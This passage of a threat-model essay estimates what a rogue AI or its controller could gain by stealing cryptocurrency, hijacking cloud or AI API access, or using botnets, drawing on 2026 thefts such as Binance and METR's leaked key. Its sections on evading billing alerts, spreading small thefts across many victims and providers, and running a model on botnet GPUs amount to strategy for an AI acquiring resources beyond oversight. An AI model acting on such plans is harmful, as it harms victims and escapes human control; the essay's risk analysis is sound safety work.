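| | Stolen | Frozen or seized early | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, stablecoins | $3.47 billion | $2.68 billion | 77% |
| Binance, everything else | $2.96 billion | $0.17 billion | 6% |
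| Bybit, almost all ether | $1.46 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |

The thieves evidently knew which coins were at risk, and rushed to exchange stablecoins for other assets. Elliptic estimates that they moved about $786 million out of stablecoins before the freezes, which is almost exactly the difference between the amounts stolen and frozen. The other coins were much safer for the thieves, and by 1 November nobody had frozen anything on the Bitcoin, Solana, NEAR or XRP networks.

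A stolen coin without an issuer can still be frozen if it is on a network with a strong operator. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can intervene in emergencies. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* reports TRM's finding that the council froze 8,426 of the stolen ether. This was about 2% of the thieves' ether, as they still held more than 420,000 elsewhere.

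The Bybit theft of February 2025 shows how little may be recovered when hardly any of the stolen money is in stablecoins that can be frozen. The hackers had altered the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed away control of a wallet while approving what looked like a routine payment. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion in ether and the amount recovered and frozen at $40 million.

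Elliptic called the 44% frozen after the Binance theft extraordinarily high, compared with about 3% for Bybit. Most of the increase over those twenty months comes from what the thieves took rather than from better police work. If the whole Binance haul had been in coins other than stablecoins, and companies had frozen the same 6% of them, the thieves would have lost about $370 million instead of $2.85 billion.

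A thief who can choose between wallets might therefore prefer ether or bitcoin. But their prices fluctuate, while a stablecoin should still be worth a dollar a year later unless the issuer has linked it to the theft and frozen it.

### Moving the rest

Stolen bitcoin is hard to freeze, but the thief has to find someone who will exchange it. On 31 October, the FBI published 628 addresses linked to the $6.3 billion Binance theft and asked exchanges, swap services and other companies to block them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). An exchange that complies can refuse a deposit or lock the account that receives it.

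Such lists go out of date quickly because anyone can create a new address for free. Voice of America cites Elliptic's finding that the thieves created a new wallet about every 30 seconds. The Block looked at five addresses that had handled about $7.4 million of the money over the weekend after the theft, and none was on the FBI's list.

Exchanges, including Binance, have also been slow or unwilling to block funds in the past. After a theft from the Korean exchange Upbit, Korean authorities complained that Binance had frozen only 17% of the assets they had flagged, according to CryptoRank's *Korean authorities claim Binance froze only a fraction of Upbit hack funds*. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced about $900 million of ether stolen by North Korea to five Binance accounts, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering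 Over 1 Trillion Won*.

Cross-chain swap services are even harder to police. This software exchanges a coin on one blockchain for a coin on another, often without identity checks. THORChain, one of the largest channels for the Bybit money, depends on many independent operators. Its technical co-founder, Chad Barraford, answered the FBI's request by pointing out that the operators had only public information, but did not say whether they would block the addresses. Earlier the same day, an unrelated technical fault had triggered an emergency pause that stopped all users, including the hackers. At Relay, which screens addresses, the hackers still moved $38 million in seven hours.

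#### What the swaps cost

Each exchange of one coin for another carries a fee, and a large sale also pushes the price down, which is called slippage. If buyers want only $2 million of a coin at the quoted price, someone selling $10 million has to accept less for the rest. A thief who expects a freeze or a new block at any moment often can't wait for more buyers, as an honest seller could.

The best figures come from Tron, a blockchain on which the hackers took about $628 million. Tether froze roughly $379 million of that, leaving $249 million. An analyst who posts as SomaXBT tracked $242 million of the remainder over two days.

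| Where the $242 million on Tron went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left Tron through bridges and swap services | $194 million | 80% |
| Stayed on Tron | $26 million | 11% |
| Fees, slippage and price moves | $22 million | 9% |

The thieves lost about 12% to fees and slippage on THORChain alone. That is far more than an ordinary customer would accept, but small compared with the losses from freezes. They also took about $1.48 billion as bitcoin, which didn't need an expensive swap because they usually convert everything else into bitcoin anyway.

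#### Scripts or an AI agent?

By 9 November, the thieves had made more than 65,000 transactions through over 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains. Their main distribution wallet on Tron paid out every hour for 31 hours, whereas the laundering after the Bybit theft had followed human working hours. This change led some people to suspect that AI agents were moving the money.

Elliptic disagreed. Its co-founder Tom Robinson said the pattern was repetitive and static, with the same amounts following the same routes at the same rhythm. When a swap service rejected a deposit, new wallets sent the money to the same place again. COINTURK's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı* reports the company's reasoning that an advanced agent would probably have worked out why the transaction failed and tried something else. Small test payments also suggested that people were making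 decisions while scripts did the routine work. On 6 November, Elliptic said the laundering was clearly automated but that it had seen no evidence of an AI agent making decisions.

Elliptic's reasoning is convincing, but it would miss an agent that chose to run a crude script. A script written by an AI would look the same on a blockchain as one written by a person. Elliptic also left open who or what chose the six bridges that came into use within 100 minutes on 30 October. Still, if ordinary scripts can already make a transaction every few seconds, a strong AI would gain little from making transactions faster. The delay comes later, when the thief needs someone to buy the coins with ordinary money.

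### From coins to cash

On 6 November, eight days after the theft, Elliptic estimated that the thieves had probably cashed out only a "negligible amount". About $3.11 billion was still in addresses linked to the attack. Another $2.85 billion was frozen, which left about $470 million unexplained. The Block noted that the thieves could have cashed out this amount, prices could have fallen since the theft, or both.

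During those eight days, the thieves had mostly exchanged one coin for another. All of these coins were still on public ledgers, where investigators could watch them. To spend them in the ordinary economy, a thief needs an exchange, a broker or a seller who accepts cryptocurrency. Elliptic expected the hackers to use over-the-counter (OTC) brokers, who arrange trades privately, and Chinese money-laundering networks. The authorities may be able to reach the accounts of these people and businesses.

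Owen and També (2026) interviewed exchanges, banks, investigators and regulators for *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, a study of this stage for the British defence institute RUSI. They found that North Korea relies heavily on outsiders. A third party may buy the stolen coins at a discount and then launder them on its own account. North Korea gets its money sooner, and the buyer takes on the risk that someone will freeze the coins.

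That risk is serious enough to justify a discount. In July 2024, Tether froze tokens in a wallet belonging to Huione, a Cambodian group whose payments business exchanged cryptocurrency for cash. The wallet had reportedly received about $35 million linked to the hack of DMM, a Japanese exchange. In December 2025, Cambodia's central bank announced that it was liquidating the payments business. Owen and També don't say how large the discount usually is, and brokers have reason to keep their rates secret.

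#### How long Bybit took

The Bybit thieves moved quickly at first. Elliptic says they laundered 499,000 ether in ten days, and according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), they had converted 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin within a month. These figures probably measure different stages, since thieves can move coins through several wallets before exchanging them for bitcoin.

Turning the money into cash took several more months. Owen and També cite an international team that monitors sanctions on North Korea, which found that the thieves had converted all of the funds into ordinary money or hard currency by September 2025. If that is right, they took up to seven months to cash out nearly everything that nobody had frozen. So Elliptic's estimate of "negligible" cash after eight days reflects how early it was made more than how much the Binance thieves will finally get.

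But they seem to have started more slowly. After eleven days, they had exchanged other coins for roughly 3,000 bitcoin, worth about $225 million. The bitcoin they had stolen directly was still where they had put it, and so was the ether in their nine largest Ethereum wallets. They may have been waiting for attention to fade, or the services they preferred may not have been able to handle more money.

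Very little of the money went through mixers, which pool coins from many users to hide who paid whom. By 9 November, Elliptic had counted about $10 million sent through shared bitcoin transactions, $15 million through the mixer Tornado Cash and $1.1 million through another service. The total was less than 1% of the roughly $3 billion that remained. A mixer can hide a deposit only among the other deposits it receives, so someone who deposits most of the money is still easy to follow.

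#### Price falls while waiting

The value of the coins can also change while the thief waits. The Bybit haul lost value within five days of the theft (Morris, 2025, *North Korean hackers pull off the biggest heist of all time*).

The fall after the Binance theft was much larger. Elliptic valued the 18,327 stolen bitcoin at $1.48 billion, which implies a price of about $81,000 each. In late November, Binance sold 7,500 bitcoin from its own protection fund for about $450 million, or $60,000 each. At that price, the stolen bitcoin would have been worth about $1.1 billion, so the fall in price alone had cost the thieves $380 million, or 26%.

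This also makes it difficult to tell how much they had laundered by then. Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack* gives a later Elliptic estimate of about $2.35 billion still in linked wallets, down from around $3 billion on 9 November. Part of the drop could be money that was hidden, but lower prices could account for much of it.

### A one-year estimate

A simple calculation can put these losses together. Let *G* be the gross take and *F* the amount frozen in the first weeks. Of what remains, the authorities later seize a share *s*, the price falls by *d*, fees and slippage take *f*, and brokers keep *b*. If the thief manages to cash out a share *c* of the rest within the year, then

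usable take = (*G* − *F*) × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*) × *c*.

All three cases below start from Elliptic's $6.43 billion.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in the first weeks (*F*) | $3.0 billion | $2.85 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Left after the freezes | $3.43 billion | $3.58 billion | $3.73 billion |
| Seized later in the year (*s*) | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Fall in price before sale (*d*) | 40% | 25% | 0% |
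| Fees and slippage (*f*) | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| Brokers' cut (*b*) | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Cashed out within a year (*c*) | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| **Usable take after one year** | **$0.32 billion** | **$1.21 billion** | **$3.44 billion** |
| Share of the gross take | 5% | 19% | 53% |

The frozen amounts come from Teng's range and Elliptic's count. The low case applies THORChain's 12% to everything, while the other two allow for the bitcoin that needs no conversion. The middle case assumes prices stay about where they were in early December. The figures for later seizures and brokers are guesses, because neither has a good published rate.

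In the middle case, the early freezes cost the thieves $2.85 billion. The fall in prices costs them another $850 million, brokers take about $360 million, and later seizures and fees take about $180 million each. That leaves $2.02 billion, and the thieves spend $1.21 billion of it within the year. They may be able to cash out the remaining $810 million later.

The share cashed out within the year is the most debatable assumption. At the pace of the Bybit laundering, roughly $200 million a month, brokers could launder everything in the middle case within twelve months, and the usable take would be about $2 billion. The slower start is a reason to assume less, but eleven days is too little evidence to predict a whole year with much confidence. The high case would require about $300 million a month, 50% more than the Bybit thieves managed. Prices could also rise, which would make even the high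 estimate too low.

If the money arrives evenly over the year, a controller who needs $500 million for chips within six months could barely raise it in the middle case. In the low case, the controller would have about $160 million by then. In either case, the controller might have almost nothing to spend for the first few weeks, despite having stolen more than $6 billion.

### Seizure years later

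A thief can still lose coins that escape the early freezes. In August 2016, a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $71 million at the time, from the exchange Bitfinex. Most of the coins sat in one wallet for years. In February 2022, American investigators announced that they had seized more than 94,000 of them, by then worth about $3.6 billion, and had arrested a married couple in New York. The husband later admitted to the hack.

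The investigators found the private keys in a file that he kept in online storage, so they could move the bitcoin themselves without needing an issuer to freeze it. A thief has to keep the keys somewhere until the coins are spent. How long the thief can hold the coins therefore depends on how well the keys are guarded and on whether the police can search the place where they are kept.

Bitcoin's price had risen so much that the seized coins were worth about fifty times the original gross take. A patient thief might have become a billionaire, but the authorities took these coins in one of the largest financial seizures on record.

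Late seizures usually recover much less. Digital Money Box's *Binance and Huobi Freeze $1.4 Million in Crypto Linked to North Korea* describes stolen coins that lay dormant before the thieves began sending them to exchanges through a complicated series of transactions. Elliptic traced the coins through a mixer, and the two exchanges froze them. The thieves had exchanged part of their haul for more than 85,000 ether, so the $1.4 million was a small fraction of the total. North Korea, unlike the Bitfinex hacker, can also keep its keys in a country where American police can't search for them.

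### Is even a small share a windfall?

Someone who steals $6 billion and can spend only 5% of it still has $300 million. That is about seventy times what AI agents took in Anthropic's simulated attacks on smart contracts newer than the agents' training data. It would easily be enough for a controller with a few rented machines and no customers to get started, and they might not care much about losing the other 95%.

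This is right as far as the amounts go. A huge theft can still be worthwhile after heavy laundering losses, and North Korea keeps stealing cryptocurrency although it surely knows the costs of laundering better than any outsider. Even the low estimate would be a life-changing sum for a small group.

Thefts of this size are extremely rare, however. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) covers thefts since 2017, but $7.4 billion of the total comes from 2026 alone, and the Binance theft accounts for about half of the total. In the nine years before 2026, North Korea stole about $5.4 billion, or $600 million a year, using the resources of a state and full-time teams of hackers. A controller planning to grow by theft should expect results closer to those of a typical theft than to the Binance theft, the largest in history.

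North Korea is also unusually well placed to spend stolen money. It already has a network of brokers, it can wait for years, and foreign police can't arrest its hackers at home. New controllers would have to find their own brokers, who might cheat them, inform on them or charge them more than established customers pay. An AI acting alone could negotiate with brokers online, as human criminals do, but would have little recourse if a broker kept the coins.

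A smaller theft might suit such a controller better. If they needed only $5 million, they could sell their coins without moving the price much, and the FBI probably wouldn't publish hundreds of their addresses. They could also look for a hosting company that accepts cryptocurrency and avoid the brokers altogether. They might then keep a much higher percentage of the money than in any of the three cases above, although they would have far less to spend.

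Stolen money is most useful to someone who can wait to spend it. An AI that has to pay for its own machines next week can't do so with bitcoin that brokers will turn into cash over the following seven months, unless someone will sell it computing power directly for the coins.

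## How much computing power can be taken from cloud providers?

A thief who steals computing power directly has no coins to launder, but can use the chips only until the provider or the paying customer cuts off access. The limit on a single theft of coins applies here in a simpler form, because most cloud customers pay afterwards and have no balance that could run out. If an account allows at most *L* dollars of use an hour and the theft lasts *T* hours, then

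value taken ≤ *L* × *T*.

A thief who uses more computing power each hour runs up a more conspicuous bill, so they will probably get fewer hours of use.

### Three kinds of stolen access

A stolen API key lets a thief use someone else's AI model. A hijacked cloud account lets the thief rent machines at the victim's expense. Breaking into the provider's own systems can give the thief control over the machines or secrets of many customers at once.

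| What the thief controls | Can the thief run their own model? | Who can see the use | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An API key | No, only the models the service offers | The account owner, from usage records and bills; the AI company, from the traffic | Either, by cancelling the key |
| A cloud account | Yes, within the account's limits | The owner, from the bill; the provider, from its machines and network | Either, by stopping the machines or locking the account |
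| The provider's own systems | Yes, if the provider has suitable machines | The provider's engineers, and customers who notice missing machines or odd charges | The provider, if necessary by cutting the power |

Being able to run one's own model matters most to an AI acting alone. An API key lets it use a company's model, but it can start a copy of itself only if the company sells access to that same model. Even then, the copy would run on the company's machines, where the company can inspect what it does.

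Thieves already do more with hijacked cloud accounts than resell them. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, Google's threat researchers found intruders who switched on extra services in a victim's account and hosted their own AI agents there. Such an account could also run a strong AI if it allowed enough GPUs.

The hosting platform Railway suffered the third kind of theft in October 2026. Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill* recounts how intruders got into its internal systems, copied its source code and decrypted secrets that customers had stored there, possibly from as many as 100,000 workspaces. Both sides used AI agents during the roughly 26 hours it took Railway to remove the intruders. Despite their access, the intruders mainly looked for customers' keys to AI services, and ran up about $740,000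 in charges. The stolen computing therefore ran on other companies' machines. Removing the intruders didn't cancel the keys they had copied, which remained usable until someone revoked them.

An intruder with the same control over a company that rents out GPUs might take far more computing power in an hour. But many of those GPUs would already be rented to customers, who would notice if they lost access.

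### The theft from METR

METR, the non-profit that estimated what rogue AI copies could earn from fraud, lost an API key in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine and had deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of it, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. For several days anyone could reach the machine, which held a key to METR's general account for publicly available models.

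METR suspects that the attacker was searching new websites for AI tools that might hold such keys. The attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it, set up lasting access to the machine, and used the key for three weeks. This used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR found no sign that the attacker got anything except the key. It keeps confidential data and access to unreleased models behind separate barriers.

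Several things kept METR from noticing. Its evaluations use enormous amounts of text and often produce strange error messages, so staff were used to both. Not every user of its internal dashboard could see the requests that the AI company had refused because the account was over its rate limit. Because the credits were free, METR didn't receive a bill or run out of budget. It also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

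METR staff eventually realised that the increase didn't come from an evaluation. They traced it to the researcher's machine, shut the machine down, replaced the keys and told the AI company. The AI company could have seen the traffic throughout, but according to METR, its own staff discovered the problem.

### What the stolen credits would buy

Renting computers with $600,000 would have paid for a fair number of GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a price of $2.80 an hour in March 2026 for the H100, an Nvidia chip that people in the industry use as a yardstick. At that price:

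$600,000 ÷ $2.80 ≈ 214,000 GPU-hours

214,000 GPU-hours ÷ 504 hours in three weeks ≈ 425 GPUs

Newer prices give a similar estimate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The same spending would rent about 434 GPUs at the first price and 337 at the second. If one copy of a strong AI needed eight H100s, 425 of them would run about 53 copies.

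The thief didn't get 425 GPUs, though, because the price of an API call also has to cover model development, staff, idle machines and some profit. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* shows that prices for the same use can differ widely. A call-centre consultancy paid about $5,500 in subscriptions for heavy use of Claude Opus 5.5 over most of September 2026. The same use would have cost about $140,000 at API list prices, more than 25 times as much.

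With the same discount, METR's $600,000 of credits would be worth about $24,000, enough to rent 17 GPUs for three weeks. That is probably too low, because subscriptions may be priced below what they cost to provide, and 425 is probably too high, so the thief's work likely ran on a number of GPUs between the two. Stealing hardware alone wouldn't have provided the model, which a thief who doesn't already have a strong AI may want more than the machines.

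Even at the high figure, the stolen credits would rent far less computing power than companies use to train their best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. (A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak performance divided by that of an H100.) In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The stolen credits would rent about 0.03% of its projected computing power.

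The other big thefts of AI access in 2026 look much the same when converted this way. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) covers a small company in Mexico. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports the largest bill, summarising findings by Google and its security firm Mandiant.

| Victim | Charges | Duration | GPU-hours at $2.80 | Time Colossus 2 would need |
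|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company in Mexico, February | $82,000 | about 2 days | 29,000 | 1 minute |
| METR, March | $600,000 | 3 weeks | 214,000 | 9 minutes |
| Railway's customers, October | $740,000 | 26 hours inside Railway | 264,000 | 11 minutes |
| Unnamed company, reported in November | nearly $1 million | under 8 hours | 357,000 | 15 minutes |

The thief who stole from the unnamed company made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in eight hours. At face value, the charges would have been enough to rent about 45,000 H100s for that time. The thief who stole from METR took less in total but kept access more than sixty times as long.

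Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a theft of a fixed size halves relative to the frontier every seven months. That might not matter to someone starting with eight GPUs, since another 425 would give them more than fifty times what they had. But the extra GPUs would bring them hardly any closer to competing with a leading AI company.

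### From resale to attack tools

The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that thieves use at other people's expense. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole a company's cloud credentials and had software for testing such credentials against ten AI services. At that stage they were only finding out what the access was worth. They also seemed to be using a program that lets many customers share a pool of stolen keys without seeing the keys, which suggested they meant to sell access.

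Brucato estimated the worst case from the limits on the account. Amazon's cloud would process up to 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) a minute with the model concerned, at an average of 1.6 cents per thousand, and the thief could do this in four regions at once:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This is *L* for one account, expressed per day. It was a calculation rather than a recorded loss, but real losses soon exceeded it. By October 2024, Sysdig (2024) put the damage at more than $100,000 a day.

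The criminals in this business have since specialised. Google's researchers found that some break into companies, while others run services the researchers call LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and resell it. One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so the researchers think Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. It has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys, but it can continue operating because it keeps getting new ones.

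In June 2026, Sysdig found someone using stolen computing power to build a hacking tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an AI model server that its operator had left open to the internet without a password. The intruder connected the server to software that examines a target, looks for known weaknesses, writes attacks and tries to break in, with the model deciding what to do at each step. Sysdig could monitor the server, and the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers captured how the tool worked.

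The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. The intruder added and rewrote stages during the day, then came back two days later with the improved version. All the targets were on private practice networks, so Sysdig saw a tool under development and no real victims. Clark acknowledges that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but taking the computing power to build it was still theft.

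Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes another hijacked AI server, which someone used against a real target, a well-known French auction site. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. An AI trying to grow by theft would need to capture more computing power than it used in its attacks, and neither case shows this happening. Both do show people combining some of the steps involved.

The hardware may also be modest. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 open servers of this type in more than 130 countries, but many could be ordinary office machines. Three of the four freely downloadable models that the intruder asked for have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A good home computer can run models of that size, while a strong AI would probably need much more. However, the owner of an open server doesn't get a bill for each request, and an owner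 who hasn't noticed that the server is open probably isn't monitoring its use.

### What providers can do

Quotas limit *L* directly. Brucato calculated that the thief could spend $46,080 a day, the most the account would allow. Amazon also made customers request access to some models, but Brucato thinks this is more likely to delay a thief than stop one, because approval came quickly and sometimes automatically. Google's researchers saw at least one thief get around an account's rate limits.

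Identity checks at sign-up don't help much against account hijacking, because the real customer has already passed them. The thief inherits a verified name, a payment method and perhaps years of good standing. The checks are a bigger obstacle to someone opening a new account with stolen money.

Billing alerts shorten *T* only if somebody reads them. The company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI, but within two days of the theft of its key it owed more than 450 times that, an increase that is easy to notice. A hard spending cap works without anyone monitoring the account, but it can also shut down the customer's own service on a busy day, so large companies may avoid setting one.

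Providers can also monitor what their machines are doing, and for years they have had to look out for illicit cryptocurrency mining. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, by Huq, Lin and colleagues, calls mining by far the most common reason for trying to hijack GPUs in the cloud. Miners tend to run the chips at full capacity for as long as they can and send their results to a mining network, a distinctive pattern that providers can look for. An AI model running on rented GPUs looks much more like other customers' work.

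Huq and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring for unusual GPU use, but they don't measure how long miners run before it detects them. The thefts of AI access give a rough idea. Intruders kept access for about a day at Railway, two days in Mexico and three weeks at METR. Thefts that nobody has discovered could have lasted longer.

Account owners often see less of what thieves do than they could. Brucato notes that Amazon's standard log recorded each call to a model, but customers had to opt in to store the prompts and answers. The thieves checked whether a victim had opted in, and the software for sharing stolen keys was designed to reject accounts that had. Turning on the fuller log might therefore have deterred some thieves as well as helped investigators.

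A provider can cut off a customer almost immediately once it decides to. The call-centre consultancy had also rented a four-GPU server at a cheap rate that lets the provider reclaim the machine, and the provider did so within minutes of the last test. Deciding takes longer, because if the provider suspends a large customer by mistake, the customer could lose a day's business and the provider could lose a contract.

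### Training runs and scattered copies

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and are usually in one place. Losing some of them can stop the run until the operators restart it from a saved version. Running a finished model, called inference, is much less easily disrupted. Each copy needs only one server or a small group, and if one copy loses its servers, the others can keep running.

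A thief who wanted 10,000 H100s for ninety days would need 21.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $60 million to rent at $2.80 an hour. That many H100s is under 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but the thief would need a hundred thefts as large as the one from METR, all from the same cluster and without a serious interruption. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out in March 2026, so a cluster of this size would probably have belonged to a customer who had reserved it months earlier and was waiting to use it.

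The leading training runs are far larger. Epoch AI projected that the biggest might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if recent growth continued. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as the site that draws the most electricity, with about 1,037 megawatts for chips and other computing equipment. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Nobody could hijack a site like that for three months without its owners finding out.

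A controller who already has a strong AI could get started by running more copies of it, or by fine-tuning it with much less training than a new model would need. For either plan, stealing a little computing power from many places would work better than seizing a cluster.

### Victims who might not notice

A patient thief would look for customers like METR, whose use is large and irregular. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on cloud computing and its bill normally rises or falls by 10%. A thief could use $100,000 of computing a month, enough to run about 49 H100s continuously, and stay within that range. If the accounts department checks only the total, the theft could last for months.

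To get 10,000 H100s this way, the thief would need about 200 such companies. If a tenth of them discovered the theft each month, the thief would have to find 20 replacements a month. Human criminals manage something like this on a smaller scale, and a strong AI could plausibly do it better, because it could divide the work of finding badly protected accounts and keeping track of them among many copies of itself.

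However, those victims would share a few large providers, and a provider can compare accounts, which no single customer can do. The same unfamiliar software appearing in dozens of companies' accounts would be much more suspicious than a 10% rise in one company's use, which means very little. A provider that recognised the software could remove all the copies it found at once. The thief could use different software for each victim and spread the victims across more providers, but that would take more work, and the providers would still control the machines.

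Victims also learn from attacks. METR now monitors its keys for unusual use and has spending alerts on them where possible. In May 2026 someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. The hackers were using AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated, and it found no sign that the hackers had obtained anything private.

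## What could a botnet do for an AI?

A botnet can be held much longer than a hijacked cloud account because it has no provider that can switch the machines off. Some botnets have lasted for decades. But most of the devices are too weak to run a strong AI, and joining many of them together helps less than one might expect.

### The largest networks

Today's big botnets consist mainly of cheap household electronics. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that four networks, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, had together infected more than three million devices by March 2026. It lists video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers as typical. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) puts Kimwolf alone at more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand smart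 televisions and set-top boxes. If both counts are right, televisions and TV boxes made up most of the total. Even the best-known networks are hard to count, and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives a range of one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf.

*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports on XCPE, a botnet that Google and its partners shut down in November. Google concluded that Videostrong, the Chinese manufacturer of the TV boxes, had installed the malware itself. Google also expects the shutdown to cut the criminals off from at least 10 million other devices.

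| Network | Devices | Main types | What police or companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | over 3 million in March 2026 | TV boxes, recorders, cameras, routers | Seized domains and servers; acted against operators in Canada and Germany |
| XCPE | over 1.3 million in November 2026 | TV boxes | Took down domains and servers; Google cut ties with the manufacturer |
| SocksEscort | about 8,000 in February 2026 | Home routers | Seized 34 domains and 23 servers |

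Some headlines give the total number of devices a botnet has ever infected. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* reports that SocksEscort infected 369,000 devices over about 16 years. The 8,000 routers it had in February 2026 were 2% of that total.

### Takedowns and rebuilding

An operator usually controls a botnet through a few servers, which the infected devices contact for instructions. Police can't visit three million homes to clean the devices, so they seize the servers and the domain names that lead to them. The devices then stop receiving instructions, but they are still badly protected, and another criminal can infect them again.

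Sality, a botnet based in Russia, survived for 23 years before the authorities and security experts brought it down in September 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to its peer-to-peer design, in which infected machines pass orders to one another without needing a central server.

New networks can grow very quickly. Kimwolf infected millions of TV boxes virtually overnight, according to Krebs, by exploiting a weakness in services that rent out home internet connections. After the security company Synthient published its research in January 2026, dozens of those services fixed the weakness, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. Vulnerable boxes clearly remained after the March operation, since the FBI and its partners moved against Popa, another network of TV boxes, in July, and Google moved against XCPE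 in November.

AI may make rebuilding faster. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses a month of logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding agent, to run a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. In March 2026 he told the agent to move the botnet to a new control server, and six minutes later the server was running. The clinic's computers did not all reconnect until two hours and forty minutes after he started, partly because he had taken a break and partly because the old server was still receiving some of the traffic.

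He moved the botnet by choice, and eight computers are far easier to manage than a million. Still, the agent wrote all the code and did most of the troubleshooting. It refused when he asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself.

### What botnets supply well

Botnets are best at jobs that each device can do alone. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many devices send traffic to one target until it can't serve its real users. The devices exchange no data with one another, so doubling their number can roughly double the traffic. The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets launched the largest flood of 2025, which reached 31.4 terabits per second for 35 seconds. If two million devices took part, each sent about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. Criminals use such floods for extortion, and some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

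A botnet also hides its user's location. Residential proxy services route a customer's traffic through somebody else's home connection, so it appears to come from an ordinary household in the right city. SocksEscort's customers used its routers to take over bank and cryptocurrency accounts. One victim, a cryptocurrency customer in New York, lost $1 million, and another, a business in Pennsylvania, lost $700,000. This kind of disguise would be very useful to an AI trying to log in to stolen accounts without revealing its location.

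Infected PCs can also hold saved passwords, including those for work accounts, which might give access to a company's cloud account. The criminal in Trend Micro's logs gave his agent one victim's stolen passwords. The agent worked out which company the victim had access to and found an internal administration page, but the session grew so long that the agent lost track of what it was doing, and the break-in failed.

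Operators can rent all of this out. The operators of the four botnets sold access to other criminals, and Videostrong let its affiliates install their own malware on its TV boxes. When the authorities shut down SocksEscort, the United States seized $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. That would rent about 146 H100s for a year at October's price of $2.74 an hour. 8,000 home routers couldn't run a useful language model. A controller who wanted computing power might therefore get more by renting out the botnet and paying for GPUs with the proceeds, but they would have to launder the money and find someone willing to rent them the machines.

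### A large model on home computers

To run an AI model, a machine has to store the model's parameters, also called weights, and read many of them for every token it writes. A router typically has less than one gigabyte of memory, and a TV box has only a few. Some home PCs have a graphics card that could run models better, so those PCs are the only devices worth considering for a large model.

Suppose a strong AI's weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and a thief controls home GPUs with 8 GB of memory each. Each GPU needs some of that memory for the text it is processing, so suppose 6 GB is left for weights. The thief then needs 1,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 167 GPUs to hold the weights.

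The thief can arrange these GPUs in a chain. The first does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the second, and so on. The last GPU produces a token and sends it back to the first, which can then start on the next one. Let *n* be the number of GPUs, *d* the delay on each link, *a* the amount of data passed along, *u* the upload speed, *w* the weights on each GPU and *m* the speed at which it reads its memory. Then

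time per token = *n* × (*d* + *a*/*u* + *w*/*m*).

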